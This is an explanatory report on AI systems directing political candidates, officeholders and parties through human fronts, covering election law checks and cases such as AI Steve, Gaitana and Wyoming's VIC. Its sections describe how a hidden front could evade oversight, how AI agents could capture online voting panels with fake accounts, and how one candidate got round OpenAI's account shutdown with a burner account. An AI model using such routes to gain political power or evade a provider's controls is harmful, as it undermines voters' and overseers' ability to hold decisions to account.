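# AI-run candidates and officeholders: what election law allows, forbids and leaves open

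## What would count as an AI running for office, and which rules would it meet?

An AI-run political actor is a candidate, officeholder, party or committee whose decisions are made by an AI system, regardless of who signs for them. No known election law lets an AI system hold elected office, but a person can run and promise to carry out whatever a particular AI system decides, and several people have done so. Legislators wrote election law with human candidates in mind, so these attempts are subject to rules made for other purposes, such as those on age, citizenship, names on the ballot and who pays for leaflets. Whether such rules would keep an AI from exercising public power through a human depends partly on the meaning of a few legal terms and partly on the details of the arrangement.

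### The legal terms

In law, a natural person is a human being, while a legal person is any entity that can own property, sue or make contracts, including a company. The owner of a bakery is a natural person. If she incorporates the business, the company becomes a legal person too, and can own the ovens and be sued in its own name.

AI systems are at present neither natural nor legal persons. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes using a European limited company as the formal legal subject while an AI system directs its operations. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes an older American version of the idea, the law professor Shawn Bayern's argument that anyone can in effect give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. Governments could also grant AI systems legal personhood directly. They have broad discretion over which entities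 become legal persons, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), though the same paper cites a 2021 survey of US court decisions that found little support among judges for extending the status to new kinds of entity. Legal personhood alone would not make an AI system eligible for elected office. A company is already a legal person, but it cannot sit on a council because candidates must meet requirements such as age and nationality.

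A qualified elector is someone who meets the legal conditions to vote. Under the English rules of 2018, a local elector had to be on the register, under no legal incapacity to vote, a Commonwealth or EU citizen, and at least 18 (Sampford Courtenay Parish Council, 2019). Parliament has since narrowed eligibility for EU citizens. Many places require candidates to be qualified electors too. Nover reported in *Introducing VIC, your AI mayor* that Wyoming's Secretary of State invoked this requirement against VIC, a chatbot behind a bid for mayor of Cheyenne, saying that "an AI bot is not a qualified elector".

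Nomination is the legal process by which a person becomes a candidate on the ballot. In England, Tamworth Borough Council's *Nomination Pack* for the May 2026 council election required each candidate to deliver by hand a nomination paper signed by two local electors, a home address form and the candidate's own signed consent.

Formal authority is the legal power to vote, sign, appoint or spend on behalf of the public. A councillor exercises it when she votes for a new car park, but the consultant whose report convinced her does not.

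### Four ways to give an AI one council seat

In the invented English town of Aldermere, the borough council has a vacant seat, and supporters of an AI system called Aster want it to decide how that seat's votes are cast.

Aster's supporters could name Aster itself as the candidate, but the form requires a date of birth and a signature, which Aster could not supply. Where voters can write in a name by hand, the supporters could skip the form and campaign anyway. VentureBeat's *From deepfakes to digital candidates* describes a scenario in which an AI persona wins this way, and predicts that election authorities would rule the result impermissible and declare the leading human the winner.

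A resident, Ruth Keane, could instead stand in her own name and tell voters in her leaflets that she will cast every vote as Aster directs. If elected, she would read Aster's output on her phone in the council chamber and raise her hand accordingly. A human who holds the candidacy or the office while an AI makes the decisions is a front, and one who tells voters about the arrangement, like Keane, is a declared front. Popular Science reported in *AI candidates are running for office* that VIC's human candidate in Cheyenne promised such an arrangement, with the chatbot doing "100% of the voting". AI Steve, a bid for the UK Parliament that Miller mentions alongside VIC in *AI Serving Elected Office*, also put an AI forward to voters.

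If Keane made the same promise to Aster's supporters but kept it from the public, she would be a hidden front. Her nomination papers and votes might look just like any other councillor's.

In the remaining route, the AI works through an organisation. Aster's supporters set up a party, Aldermere Forward, in which Aster picks the candidates, writes the manifesto and decides where the donations go, while human officers sign the required documents. A councillor who wins under the party's name may decide every vote for herself. Aster's influence over her comes from having chosen her and from deciding whether she can stand for the party again. Aster could also run a campaign committee that fields no candidates, deciding which of other people's candidates it supports. These arrangements can be combined, since nothing prevents an AI-run party from fielding hidden fronts.

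### Who decides when the human and the AI disagree?

Most AI in politics affects what voters read and hear before an election but doesn't determine how the winner votes afterwards, so it doesn't count as an AI running for office. Many campaigns use AI for writing. In October 2026 the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026), reported that campaigns short of money had rapidly adopted several AI tools, often without the candidate saying so publicly. A Washington Post report, relayed in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), found 39 congressional candidates who had declared payments for an OpenAI subscription. Some campaigns also let a chatbot imitate the candidate. *AI Bots Are Impersonating Political Candidates In Midterm Text Message Campaigns* (Prior, 2026) describes bots that hold personalised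 text conversations with thousands of potential voters at once, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) covers campaigns that text voters in this way to hear their views and sometimes to change them. Deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people, raise separate problems.

The difference between such cases and an AI-run political actor is who decides when the human and the AI disagree. Suppose Aster's output favours closing Aldermere's library, and Keane thinks that would be a mistake. If she votes to keep the library open, she is a councillor with an adviser, even if she follows the advice on every other vote that year. If she votes to close it because she has promised to follow Aster, she is a front. She could also be a front for planning only, if she hands over planning decisions but keeps the budget for herself.

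The test is hard to apply because it depends on the rule Keane actually follows, which outsiders can only infer from what she has promised or from votes she casts against her own stated opinion. She can always vote the other way, whatever she has promised, so in one sense she makes every decision herself. And if she never happens to disagree with Aster, her voting record doesn't show what she would have done in a disagreement.

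We can already practise applying it to businesses. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Lukas Petersson, co-founder of the startup Andon Labs, claims its AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and a payment card) run shops and cafés without a single human decision-maker. Two months later, The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) described one of them in more detail, an agent called Luna that manages a shop in San Francisco. A worker had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had generated an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so people at Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the policy and assess the worker against it. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said the lab would step in over an illegal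 or unethical decision. Humans therefore have the final decision on dismissals, but Luna seems to have made decisions about stock by itself, since it ordered 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 on the shop floor.

*AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026) has a title that overstates AI's role in StarkFreedom, a super PAC launched by the activist Aaron Day in September 2026. A super PAC is an American committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The article reported that StarkFreedom would spend up to $2.5 million on third-party candidates for the US Senate and use AI for research, polling, legal drafting, campaign content and digital operations. *Aaron Day Organizes Stark Freedom PAC* (Ballot Access News, 2026) listed six nominees who would benefit. Day chose the committee's purpose, which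 was to punish the Republicans by drawing votes away from them, and neither account describes any decision on which software could overrule him. By the disagreement test, Day therefore runs the committee, even if AI does most of the staff work.

### What AI agents can do unaided

AI systems can now keep up with the work of an elected seat. A few years ago they could not, and giving one a seat would have been a stunt. The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the measure describes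 how hard a task is and does not directly show how long a system can run without supervision. The tasks have come mainly from software, where a program can check the answer.

AI models' judgment lags behind their other abilities. METR also had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

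Andon Labs' café in Stockholm comes closer to the daily business of a town. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that an agent built on Google's Gemini arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got permits for outdoor seating. But it managed the café poorly, spending more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget in about a month against $5,700 in sales, and buying canned tomatoes that nothing on the menu used.

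A council seat is in some ways the easier job. Council staff write the papers, and a councillor only has to vote for or against, or abstain. The human front attends in the chamber and provides a legal identity, much as Andon Labs formally employs the workers Luna manages. Weak judgment is a good reason for voters to reject the arrangement, but it could still work in practice, and the qualifications for an English councillor include no test of judgment.

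Reliability may be the more immediate problem. The Next Web reported that when two doctors visited Luna's shop in June, the agent was offline and the employee on duty could not take their money because nobody had authorised it. Similarly, an officeholder who acts as a front for an AI would have to decide for herself or abstain if the AI went offline just before a vote.

### Where the law can intervene

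There are seven possible legal checks between Aster's supporters and a vote in the chamber. The details here are from England, and other countries arrange the same checks differently.

1. Eligibility rules settle who may hold the seat at all. The Local Government Act 1972 requires a qualifying nationality, an age of at least 18, and a link to the area: a place on its electoral register, or twelve months of living there, working there or occupying premises there. A server in Aldermere would not help Aster, which has no nationality and no age in the relevant sense. Keane passes. She also vouches for herself, since neither the Electoral Commission nor the returning officer (the official who runs the election) can confirm that a candidate qualifies, as the Electoral Commission's *Guidance for Candidates at Parish council elections in England* (2024) warns.

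2. Nomination checks that an identifiable human consents to stand and that some local voters back the candidacy. Tamworth's forms require original signatures, a proposer and a seconder from the electoral register, and a consent that the candidate signs and dates in front of a witness. The candidate declares that she is qualified and that no disqualification applies. She makes no declaration about who will decide her votes.

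3. Ballot-name rules check that voters can tell whom they are choosing. A candidate may appear under a name she commonly uses, unless the returning officer thinks it likely to mislead or confuse electors, or finds it obscene or offensive. Beside the name she may put a registered party description or the word "Independent", or leave the space blank. This has an odd result for Keane. If she stands without a party she cannot describe herself on the ballot paper as Aster's front, however much she wants to, so a voter who has missed her leaflets sees the same entry that a hidden front would have.

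4. Campaign-money law checks where money comes from, who spends it and who answers for the accounts. Tamworth's candidates must name an election agent, who signs to accept the post, or act as their own. A human name therefore stands behind the campaign even if Aster chose every leaflet and every advertisement.

5. An oath, or a signed declaration in its place, checks that the winner personally takes on the duties of the office. Its bearing on a front turns on the wording: a promise to perform the duties asks less of Keane than a promise to use her own judgment.

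6. Rules on conduct in office check how the holder uses formal authority. They cover such matters as who may cast a vote, which powers a member may delegate and to whom, what she may do with confidential papers, and which interests she has to disclose. These rules come closest to the actual relation between Keane and Aster, because they apply while she is using the power that its supporters want.

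7. Removal rules check whether someone who has already won may stay. Section 80 of the Local Government Act applies the same grounds to candidates and to sitting members in England. They include a paid post under the council, a bankruptcy restrictions order, and a prison sentence of three months or more in the five years before the election or at any time since. None of the grounds in that section concerns how a councillor makes up her mind, so under section 80 Keane could follow Aster on every vote and keep her seat until the next election.

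## Who else has tried to put an AI into office, and how far did they get?

No candidate who promised to obey an AI is known to have won an election. Candidates in Britain, Japan and Colombia have campaigned on versions of that promise, and a Japanese party has announced an AI leader. Most of them promised less than their publicity suggested. In Britain and Colombia, groups of human volunteers would have had the final say over the software.

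### AI Steve in Brighton

In the UK general election of July 2024, businessman Steve Endacott stood in the constituency of Brighton Pavilion and campaigned through an avatar called AI Steve. He chaired Neural Voice, a company that makes voice assistants for businesses. NBC New York (2024) reported that AI Steve was one of seven characters the company had built to show off its technology. The avatar spoke in a version of Endacott's voice, and its face replaced his on the campaign leaflet.

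In The Independent's *Meet AI Steve*, Endacott said that in Parliament he would be "directed entirely by my constituents via AI Steve", and called himself "a bit of a numpty being told what to do". According to Popular Science, he intended to follow the system's policy even when he disagreed with it.

Constituents could talk to AI Steve at any hour, and a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) would answer from a database of Endacott's policies. If the database held nothing on the subject, the software would search the internet and then press the constituent to suggest a policy. It would also transcribe and summarise the conversations. Local volunteers whom Endacott called creators would discuss ideas with AI Steve and propose policies. A second group, the validators, would score each proposal from 1 to 10 in a weekly email. Any proposal that scored more than 50% would become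 policy, and Endacott would vote accordingly.

He wanted validators who he thought represented ordinary people, especially Brighton residents with a long commute. He told NBC New York he was looking for thousands of them, but Fox News' *UK parliamentary candidate runs as 'first AI lawmaker' with interactive AI avatar* (2024) put the number at 500, less than 1% of the constituency's electorate.

If Endacott was a front, he was one for the validators, a panel of people, rather than for AI Steve, which collected and sorted the ideas that reached them. One of his policies, as he explained to Booker-Lewis (2024) in *Election Q&A with Steve AI*, was to raise national insurance, a tax on earnings, from 8% to 12%. If the validators had scored it badly, his pledge would have required him to drop it, even if he liked it and AI Steve's summaries favoured it. He told The Independent, "We're not aiming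 to make decisions by computer."

The software would still have had some influence, because the validators might never have had a chance to vote on a complaint it left out of its summaries. The Independent reported that the creators would propose the policies, while Fox News reported that the AI would formulate them. The Conversation's *Britain's first AI politician claims he will bring trust back to politics* warned that voters might not be able to follow how AI Steve had processed their proposals. It also asked who would answer for a mistake: Endacott, the AI's creators, or the voters who had contributed to its positions.

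The scoring rule also left gaps. On a scale that starts at 1, an average score of 5.2 is more than half the maximum but below the middle of the scale, so it is unclear whether it should pass. A bigger problem is that the validators were to score policies, whereas MPs vote on bills and amendments, sometimes several in one evening. If the validators had rejected a 12% rate, Endacott still would not have known how to vote on another party's bill to set it at 10%. Either he or the software would have had to decide, and outsiders would have struggled to tell which had.

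The pledge also came in weaker forms. The statement to voters in *AI Steve* (2024), on Democracy Club's candidate information site, described Endacott's votes as "guided by" the feedback that AI Steve gathered, and credited Endacott with many of the initial policy ideas. A voter who read only that statement could reasonably have expected an ordinary MP who received an unusually large amount of feedback.

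Endacott did get "AI" onto the ballot paper, as part of his name. He stood as an independent because his party, Smarter UK, had not been registered in time, so he had no party description to put beside his name. Brighton and Hove News' *Candidates announced for general election* (2024) listed the nominee as "Steve Ai – Independent", and the official result in UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024* has "AI, Steve", as if AI were a surname. He probably relied on the rule about commonly used names.

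Officials let the candidacy go ahead. According to Fox News, the Electoral Commission told reporters that the MP would be the elected candidate and not "any AI generated application they choose to use". So Endacott would have held the seat if he had won, but the Commission's answer didn't cover whether he could promise his votes to an AI system.

AI Steve won 179 of 52,363 valid votes, or 0.3%, and came last of eight candidates. The Official Monster Raving Loony Party, a long-running joke party, got 257. Two years earlier, Endacott had won 487 votes as a Conservative in a single council ward in Rochdale, also coming last. After news of the launch leaked online, AI Steve received about 1,000 calls in one night, far more than its eventual vote total, though many of the callers may have lived outside the constituency.

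Neural Voice later worked with Mark Sewards, a Labour MP from Leeds, on an AI version of him, according to The Independent's *Politician claims he’s created ‘UK’s first virtual MP’*. Sewards declared it as £3,000 of support in kind, received in August 2025, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Mark Sewards*. A talking copy like this, like the texting bots in American campaigns, is only a tool if the politician still decides how to vote. AI Steve was unusual because Endacott promised to give up that decision.

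### Gaitana in Colombia

A Colombian campaign made a similar offer in March 2026, for seats in Congress reserved for Indigenous communities. Its public face was Gaitana, a blue-skinned avatar with a robotic voice, named after a 16th-century Indigenous leader. According to Lozada and Chandran, in *An AI avatar is running to represent Indigenous voters in Colombia*, Carlos Redondo, an engineer from the Zenú community on the Caribbean coast, created the avatar with other members of the community.

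Colombian law does not allow non-humans to register as candidates, so two people registered instead. *‘Gaitana IA’* (Acosta, 2026) identifies them as Redondo, who ran for the Senate, and Luz Rincón, an Embera-Katío sociologist who ran for the House of Representatives. Voters chose them by marking the letters "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence, according to Ynetnews' *AI enters politics*. Colombia's registration authority, the Registraduría, accepted the candidacy, and Acosta reported that the authority's reasons for accepting it became one of the questions surrounding the campaign.

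Accounts differ somewhat on how Gaitana would decide. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race*, members would vote yes or no on a bill, and whichever side passed 50% would determine the vote in Congress. Natalia Aase, one of the project's founders, told Acosta that users of the platform would reach a consensus on an initiative, and then the humans in the seats would "decide the direction of the proposed laws". Aase's version would give Redondo a good deal of room to use his own judgment, whereas in the first version an online majority could force him to vote against it.

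The AI would not overrule anyone in either version. Aase said that humans were leading the project, and that the software organised what users submitted and was not a generative system like ChatGPT. She described it as a digital form of how the community already makes decisions, by sitting around tables to discuss matters such as fishing or women's health.

An AI could also have gained control through the users. Aase said that at least 100 people had to approve a decision, and that this protected against corruption because "you cannot manipulate a hundred if you don't even know who they are". But if nobody knows who they are, it is also hard to tell whether they are a hundred people. Unless the platform checked identities well, someone with AI agents could open many accounts and vote with all of them. The project used a blockchain, a shared record that is difficult to alter, which protects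 recorded votes but doesn't prove that a human cast them. AI Steve's email panel would have needed similar checks. A candidate who sincerely promised to obey the public could thus become a front for an AI without knowing it.

Gaitana won fewer than 3,000 votes, under 2% of the total for the Indigenous seat, and neither candidate was successful.

### Larger promises in Japan

Michihito Matsuda proposed giving the AI itself a larger role. In April 2018 Matsuda, then 44, ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, and urged voters to let AI "determine policies by gathering city data", according to SoraNews24's *Candidate running for mayor in one of Tokyo's districts wants AI* (2018). He mentioned no panel of residents to approve the results. But Oddity Central's *World's First AI Mayoral Candidate Promises Fair and Balanced Politics* explained that he meant to make the most of AI in running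 the city, which sounds more like a mayor using a powerful tool.

The disagreement test gives no clear answer here. A mayor makes appointments, negotiates and handles emergencies, and we can't tell from a slogan about city data what Matsuda would have done if he thought the AI's output was wrong. No AI system in 2018 could have run a city. I would therefore call AI the theme of his first AI campaign, although he may well have meant to obey such a system once one existed.

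Some reporters took the AI theme literally. One wrote that a robot named Michihito Matsuda had "garnered 4,000 votes", in a story preserved by News Sniffer, a site that keeps old versions of articles. Matsuda is a man, and he came third in the 2018 election. He had also stood in 2014, when he won 3,509 votes against 31,828 for the winner, Hiroyuki Abe, who won again in 2018. Matsuda's gain of about 500 votes may have come from running as the AI mayor or from a different field of candidates.

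According to *Could Japan soon be governed by chatbots?* (Patrick, 2025), Matsuda had run for mayor three times and for governor of Tokyo once by July 2025. He won nearly 3,000 votes in the contest for governor, which had 56 candidates. He runs formally as a "representative of AI", because a machine can't stand for office. His plan has also become more definite. Citizens would register their views online, an AI would turn them into policy, and anyone could inspect the algorithms and correct their errors. This plan is closer to a promise of obedience than the 2018 speech was, but whoever controls the revisions to the algorithms could change any decision they disliked.

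The Path to Rebirth party tried to make an AI its leader instead. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor, founded the party in January 2025. All 42 of its candidates for the Tokyo assembly lost in June, and all ten for the upper house of the national parliament lost in July, Tokyo Weekender reported. Ishimaru then left. Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student who researches AI, won the contest to succeed him and announced that the new leader would be an AI with a penguin avatar. Okumura described himself as its assistant.

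Okumura became the leader on paper because "legally, the representative must be a natural person", he said in remarks quoted by The Blaze. TRT World reported that the AI would make decisions such as how to divide the party's resources among its members, but would not dictate their political activities. When he made the announcement, Okumura had not decided when or how the AI would start work. He told CNN that AI would eventually take over all of the party's decisions.

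This resembles Aster's party, Aldermere Forward. A party that lets its members choose their own policies controls little except resources, so handing those to an AI would transfer real power. If the penguin's output favoured one candidate and Okumura preferred another, his promise to "entrust decision-making to AI" implies that he would accept the AI's choice, although he would still be the person who could legally move the money.

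Denmark's Synthetic Party, founded in 2022, used AI at an earlier stage. NBC New York mentioned a Danish party of that year with a platform derived from AI. A platform sets out what a party wants when the campaign begins, but it can't settle a later disagreement between an elected member and the AI. Unless the party also promises to follow the AI's decisions, people still make the decisions, though the party's ideas come from AI.

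### Chatbots put forward as candidates

Supporters have also presented chatbots as candidates without offering a human who would take the seat. Patrick mentions one called Alisa, put forward in 2017 to run against Vladimir Putin in the 2018 Russian presidential election. The Belarusian opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya presented Yas Gaspadar, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, as a 35-year-old parliamentary candidate from Minsk. Its platform included free elections and a ban on importing nuclear weapons.

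Gaspadar was a protest against an election in which genuine opponents risked prison. "He cannot be arrested!" Tsikhanouskaya wrote, according to Popular Science. A human front would have undermined the protest, because the authorities could have arrested that person, but it would also have been the only practical way to get the chatbot's decisions into parliament. The disagreement test doesn't apply, because nobody had promised to carry out Gaspadar's decisions.

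### Why these cases say nothing about hidden fronts

The AI candidates that appear in the news are those whose backers wanted publicity. Endacott admitted to The Independent that AI Steve was "a provocative title to get attention". Tsikhanouskaya wanted to embarrass a government, and Okumura held a press conference. Someone secretly fronting for an AI would avoid publicity, so we would expect to know of no such cases whether there were none or dozens.

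The low votes are also weak evidence about what the public would accept. Most of these candidates were outsiders with little money or organisation, and such candidates usually lose. Brighton Pavilion was a safe Green seat, where the winner took 55%. An established politician making the same promise in a winnable seat would be a better test, but none of these cases included one. Still, supporters of an AI who cared more about power than publicity would have reason, after winning only 179 votes, to say less about the AI next time.

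Hidden fronts may be more likely to come from people already in office than from people running novelty campaigns. Patrick reports that Kentaro Motomura, mayor of Sagamihara, Japan, has begun answering his city council with responses based entirely on AI drafts, and suspects that politicians elsewhere have done so in secret. Motomura was open about it, and someone who reads out a draft may have checked and agreed with every line. But a politician who started with drafts could gradually come to accept the AI's decisions too, without promising anyone that she would, and no nomination form or press conference would show when she became a front.

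The table compares the five attempts in which an identifiable human stood for election or led a party on the AI's behalf, including VIC.

| Attempt | Human | What the AI was to do | Name on the papers | What officials did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuda, Tama, Japan, 2018 | Michihito Matsuda | Determine city policy from data; no clear rule for disagreements | Michihito Matsuda | Let him stand | About 4,000 votes, third place |
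| VIC, Cheyenne, US, 2024 | Victor Miller | Make all the mayor's decisions, with Miller carrying them out | Miller's own name | Wyoming's Secretary of State objected | Not elected |
| AI Steve, Brighton Pavilion, UK, 2024 | Steve Endacott | Gather and develop policies; human validators had the last word | Steve AI | Let him stand; the Electoral Commission said the human would be the MP | 179 votes, last of eight |
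| Path to Rebirth, Japan, 2025 | Koki Okumura | Share out party resources, with a larger role later | Okumura, as the party's legal representative | No candidacy to rule on | No votes, since the AI plan came after the party's defeats |
| Gaitana, Colombia, 2026 | Carlos Redondo and Luz Rincón | Organise users' proposals and votes; a human majority decided | The two humans registered; "IA" on the ballot | Accepted the candidacy | Under 3,000 votes, less than 2% |

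## What happened when Wyoming officials had to rule on an AI's human front?

Since 2024, two men in Wyoming have filed for three offices after promising to obey a chatbot called VIC. Officials let two of the candidacies go ahead and rejected the third because of the name the candidate wanted on the ballot. None of the officials ruled on whether a candidate may promise to let an AI make his decisions.

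### A library worker files as "Vic"

Victor Miller, then 42, worked for the public library in Cheyenne, partly on the grounds crew and partly helping visitors with computers (Thier, 2024, *The rise and fall of America’s AI mayoral candidate*). The city had refused his request for some records because he made it anonymously. Kelly, in *Mayor AI?*, quotes him as saying that an AI "would have known the law and I would have gotten the records". He built VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and trained it on thousands of documents from the town's council meetings (Live Science, *OpenAI shuts down AI agent that was 'running for mayor' in Wyoming*).

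NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election* reports that if Miller became mayor, he would attend ceremonies and events while VIC signed or vetoed legislation and made the political decisions. He called himself VIC's "meat avatar", which makes him a declared front. He is a clearer example than Endacott in Brighton because his plan put no panel of humans between the software and the decision.

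Miller would still have had some influence. He had built VIC and planned to give it the information it needed in office, so he could have changed a decision by leaving out a document. VIC's ideals were already close enough to his own that Thier asked why he didn't run himself. Miller replied that he was part of the problem too.

Miller filed in person on May 31, 2024. Candidates had to write their name on the city's form "exactly as you wish it to appear on the ballot", and he wrote "Vic". Wolfson (2024) reported in *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK* that Kristina Jones, the city clerk, certified the application that day.

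On June 10 Chuck Gray, Wyoming's Secretary of State, urged Jones to reject it. *AI-assisted mayoral candidate in Wyoming sparks legal questions* (Straight Arrow News) quotes him as saying, "Wyoming does not permit an artificial intelligence bot to run for any office". *Chuck Gray Wants To Shut Down Wyoming’s First AI Candidate* (Wolfson, 2024) describes two objections in his letter. The first was that only a qualified elector can run in Wyoming, and VIC was not a real person, an adult or a US citizen. The second was that Miller might have broken the law on ballot names by writing "VIC" instead of his full name, since candidates must use the name by which they are "generally known". Gray acknowledged that Miller was a registered voter and a qualified elector.

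These objections don't fit together well. If VIC was the candidate, then "VIC" was an accurate name for an ineligible candidate. If "VIC" was a false name for Miller, then the candidate was an eligible human who had filled in one line of a form wrongly. Lawyers often make incompatible arguments in case one fails, but here the first objection would have ended Miller's candidacy, while the second required only a correction.

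Jones replied on June 12 that she disagreed, because Miller had filled in the paperwork, supplied his own contact details and met the legal definition of a candidate. She thought the pledge made no difference to whether he could stand, writing that he was "still the candidate" even if he had decided "to receive direction from an AI Bot". No other Wyoming official is known to have addressed the pledge so directly. She also believed that only county or state officials, not a municipal clerk, had the power to interfere with a candidate's choice of name.

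Miller made Jones's position harder to defend by telling Wolfson that he had filled in the form on behalf of VIC, and that he supplied the human qualities VIC needed to be eligible. By that account, the chatbot was the real candidate. Brad Lund, a lawyer in the county attorney's office, confirmed that the case raised the question of whether one person can file for another. But Miller also said he would happily add his surname, and complained that nobody had objected when the mayor, Patrick Collins, left out his middle name.

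### The county's ruling of July 5

Laramie County, which includes Cheyenne, had to make the decision. "It is new territory," the county clerk, Debra Lee, told the Wyoming Tribune Eagle. On July 5, Lee announced in *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) that the ballot would list Victor Miller and that the county had no AI candidate.

She decided that VIC could not run because only qualified electors can be candidates, and VIC was not a registered voter. Miller could run, but not under the name VIC. The law allows a familiar name on the ballot to prevent confusion, and people did not generally know Miller as VIC. She cited "countless interviews" in which he had distinguished between himself as the meat avatar and the program he called VIC.

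Miller lost the name because he was open about the chatbot. "Vic" is a common short form of Victor, and he might have had a good claim to it if he had introduced himself as Vic for years and never mentioned a chatbot.

Lund explained the county's reasoning to Wolfson (2024), in *AI Candidate Can Run For Cheyenne Mayor, But Won't Be On Ballot*. The main issue was who the true candidate was, and the county concluded that it was Miller. Lund compared "VIC" to a candidate who files only as "Buck". Even if many people know him by that name, some voters can't tell which Buck they are choosing. The county never considered barring Miller from running. Its "only major concern", he said, was that humans should run the government.

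The ruling only partly addressed that concern, because it ensured that a human would hold the office if Miller won but not that a human would make the decisions. On the day of the ruling, Miller repeated that VIC would make them and told Wolfson, "He's 100% what you're voting for." He called the ruling "lukewarm" and said he would add letters to the acronym until VIC stood for "VICTOR MILLER".

Daniel Singh, a Republican state representative from Cheyenne, thought the county had made the logical decision. He wasn't worried about future AI campaigns, because Wyoming already requires candidates to be registered voters and qualified electors. But Miller was a qualified elector, so his plan to hold the office for VIC met that requirement.

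*Political newcomers seek to beat U.S. House, Senate incumbents in Wyoming*, a wire story carried by ABC News, said local officials had allowed VIC, "in essence, to appear on the ballot as Miller". Lee described the outcome differently, but both descriptions are fair. Lee was describing who would hold the office, and the wire story who would be using it. A voter who had missed the news would have learned from the ballot only who would hold the office, because the ruling that prevented confusion about the candidate's name also removed the only hint of the arrangement.

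At the primary on August 20, Miller came fourth of six candidates with 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%, while Collins received 6,286. Only the top two could go on to the general election. David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, had told Kelly that no legislation was needed because "no one is going to vote for an AI chatbot". Miller told Thier that most of his voters must have been strangers, because he has only a handful of family and friends. His share of the vote was nearly nine times what AI Steve had won in Brighton the month before.

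### OpenAI closes the account

On June 18, while the county was still considering the application, OpenAI shut down the public version of VIC on its own initiative. It told CNN that Miller had violated its policies, which prohibited "engaging in political campaigning or lobbying", including producing campaign material aimed at particular groups of people. OpenAI also acted against the ChatGPT tool on AI Steve's website, and the site continued without it.

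By enforcing its terms of use, OpenAI briefly disrupted VIC's work more than the officials did. It did not have to decide whether VIC was a qualified elector or whether Miller was allowed to obey VIC. Miller soon got around the enforcement. VIC still worked on his own ChatGPT account, and he planned to take it to a Cheyenne library with a microphone so that voters could question it. He then built a nearly identical VIC 2.0 on what he called a "burner account", also with OpenAI. After the election, he told Thier that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not found him "in the dark corridors of OpenAI just yet", and VIC 2.0 was still working at that point.

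Miller was easy to catch the first time because he had given interviews to dozens of news outlets. An officeholder who secretly acted as an AI's front could ask a chatbot how to vote on a zoning application and look much like any other customer. The OpenAI policy that CNN quoted covered campaigning and lobbying, so OpenAI could have used it to stop VIC from asking for votes in June. The policy might not have applied after the election, because a mayor who asks an AI whether to veto an ordinance is not campaigning or lobbying.

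A front who loses access to one company's model can also switch to another. Miller had said he would move to Llama 3, a Meta model that users can download and run themselves, if OpenAI cut him off. Once a front has a capable model on his own hardware, the company that made it can't shut off his access. Miller later worked on a custom-made AI for governance, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026).

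Lund saw the closure as a reason to worry about government by AI, because the company behind the AI could switch it off at once. "In that situation, you'd have to deal with the people behind it," he said. The control that let OpenAI interrupt the campaign could also have given it influence over Cheyenne if Miller had become mayor and relied on its model. For example, an update that made VIC more willing to raise taxes could have changed the city's policy without Miller or the voters choosing it, and Miller's promise would still have bound him to follow the new version.

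### "Victor" for the US Senate

After losing, Miller announced the Rational Governance Alliance, an organisation meant to put AI in charge of decisions in public office, with humans as "the legal and physical intermediaries". On May 19, 2026, he announced two more candidacies (McFarland, 2026, *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot*). He would run for the US Senate as a Republican and his nephew Landon Miller would run for Cheyenne's city council, both as meat avatars for VIC.

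In 2024 Secretary of State Gray could only urge Jones to act, because municipal clerks certify municipal candidates in Wyoming. Victor Miller's Senate application went to Gray's own office, which rejected it. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026) attributes the rejection to the rules on ballot names. Miller had applied under his first name alone. After consulting the state's Attorney General, the office asked him to resubmit the form properly and to clarify that he was a qualified elector "rather than an AI bot". He never submitted a form that met the requirements.

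The question was strange because Gray had acknowledged two years earlier that Miller was a qualified elector. Miller's registration could have lapsed since then, but he was still human. The answer would also not have affected the pledge, since Miller could have truthfully confirmed that he was human and then promised every Senate vote to VIC. Gray declared that a candidate "must be a human being, NOT an AI bot", but that rule was why Miller had offered himself as a meat avatar.

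Miller sued in federal court in *Miller v. Gray*, number 2:26-cv-172, before Judge Alan B. Johnson (Winger, 2026, *Wyoming Republican U.S. Senate Candidate Files Federal Lawsuit*). McFarland counted 11 claims in the complaint, including claims alleging violations of free speech, equal protection and due process under the US Constitution, several alleging violations of the Wyoming constitution, and one that Gray's office had exceeded its proper role.

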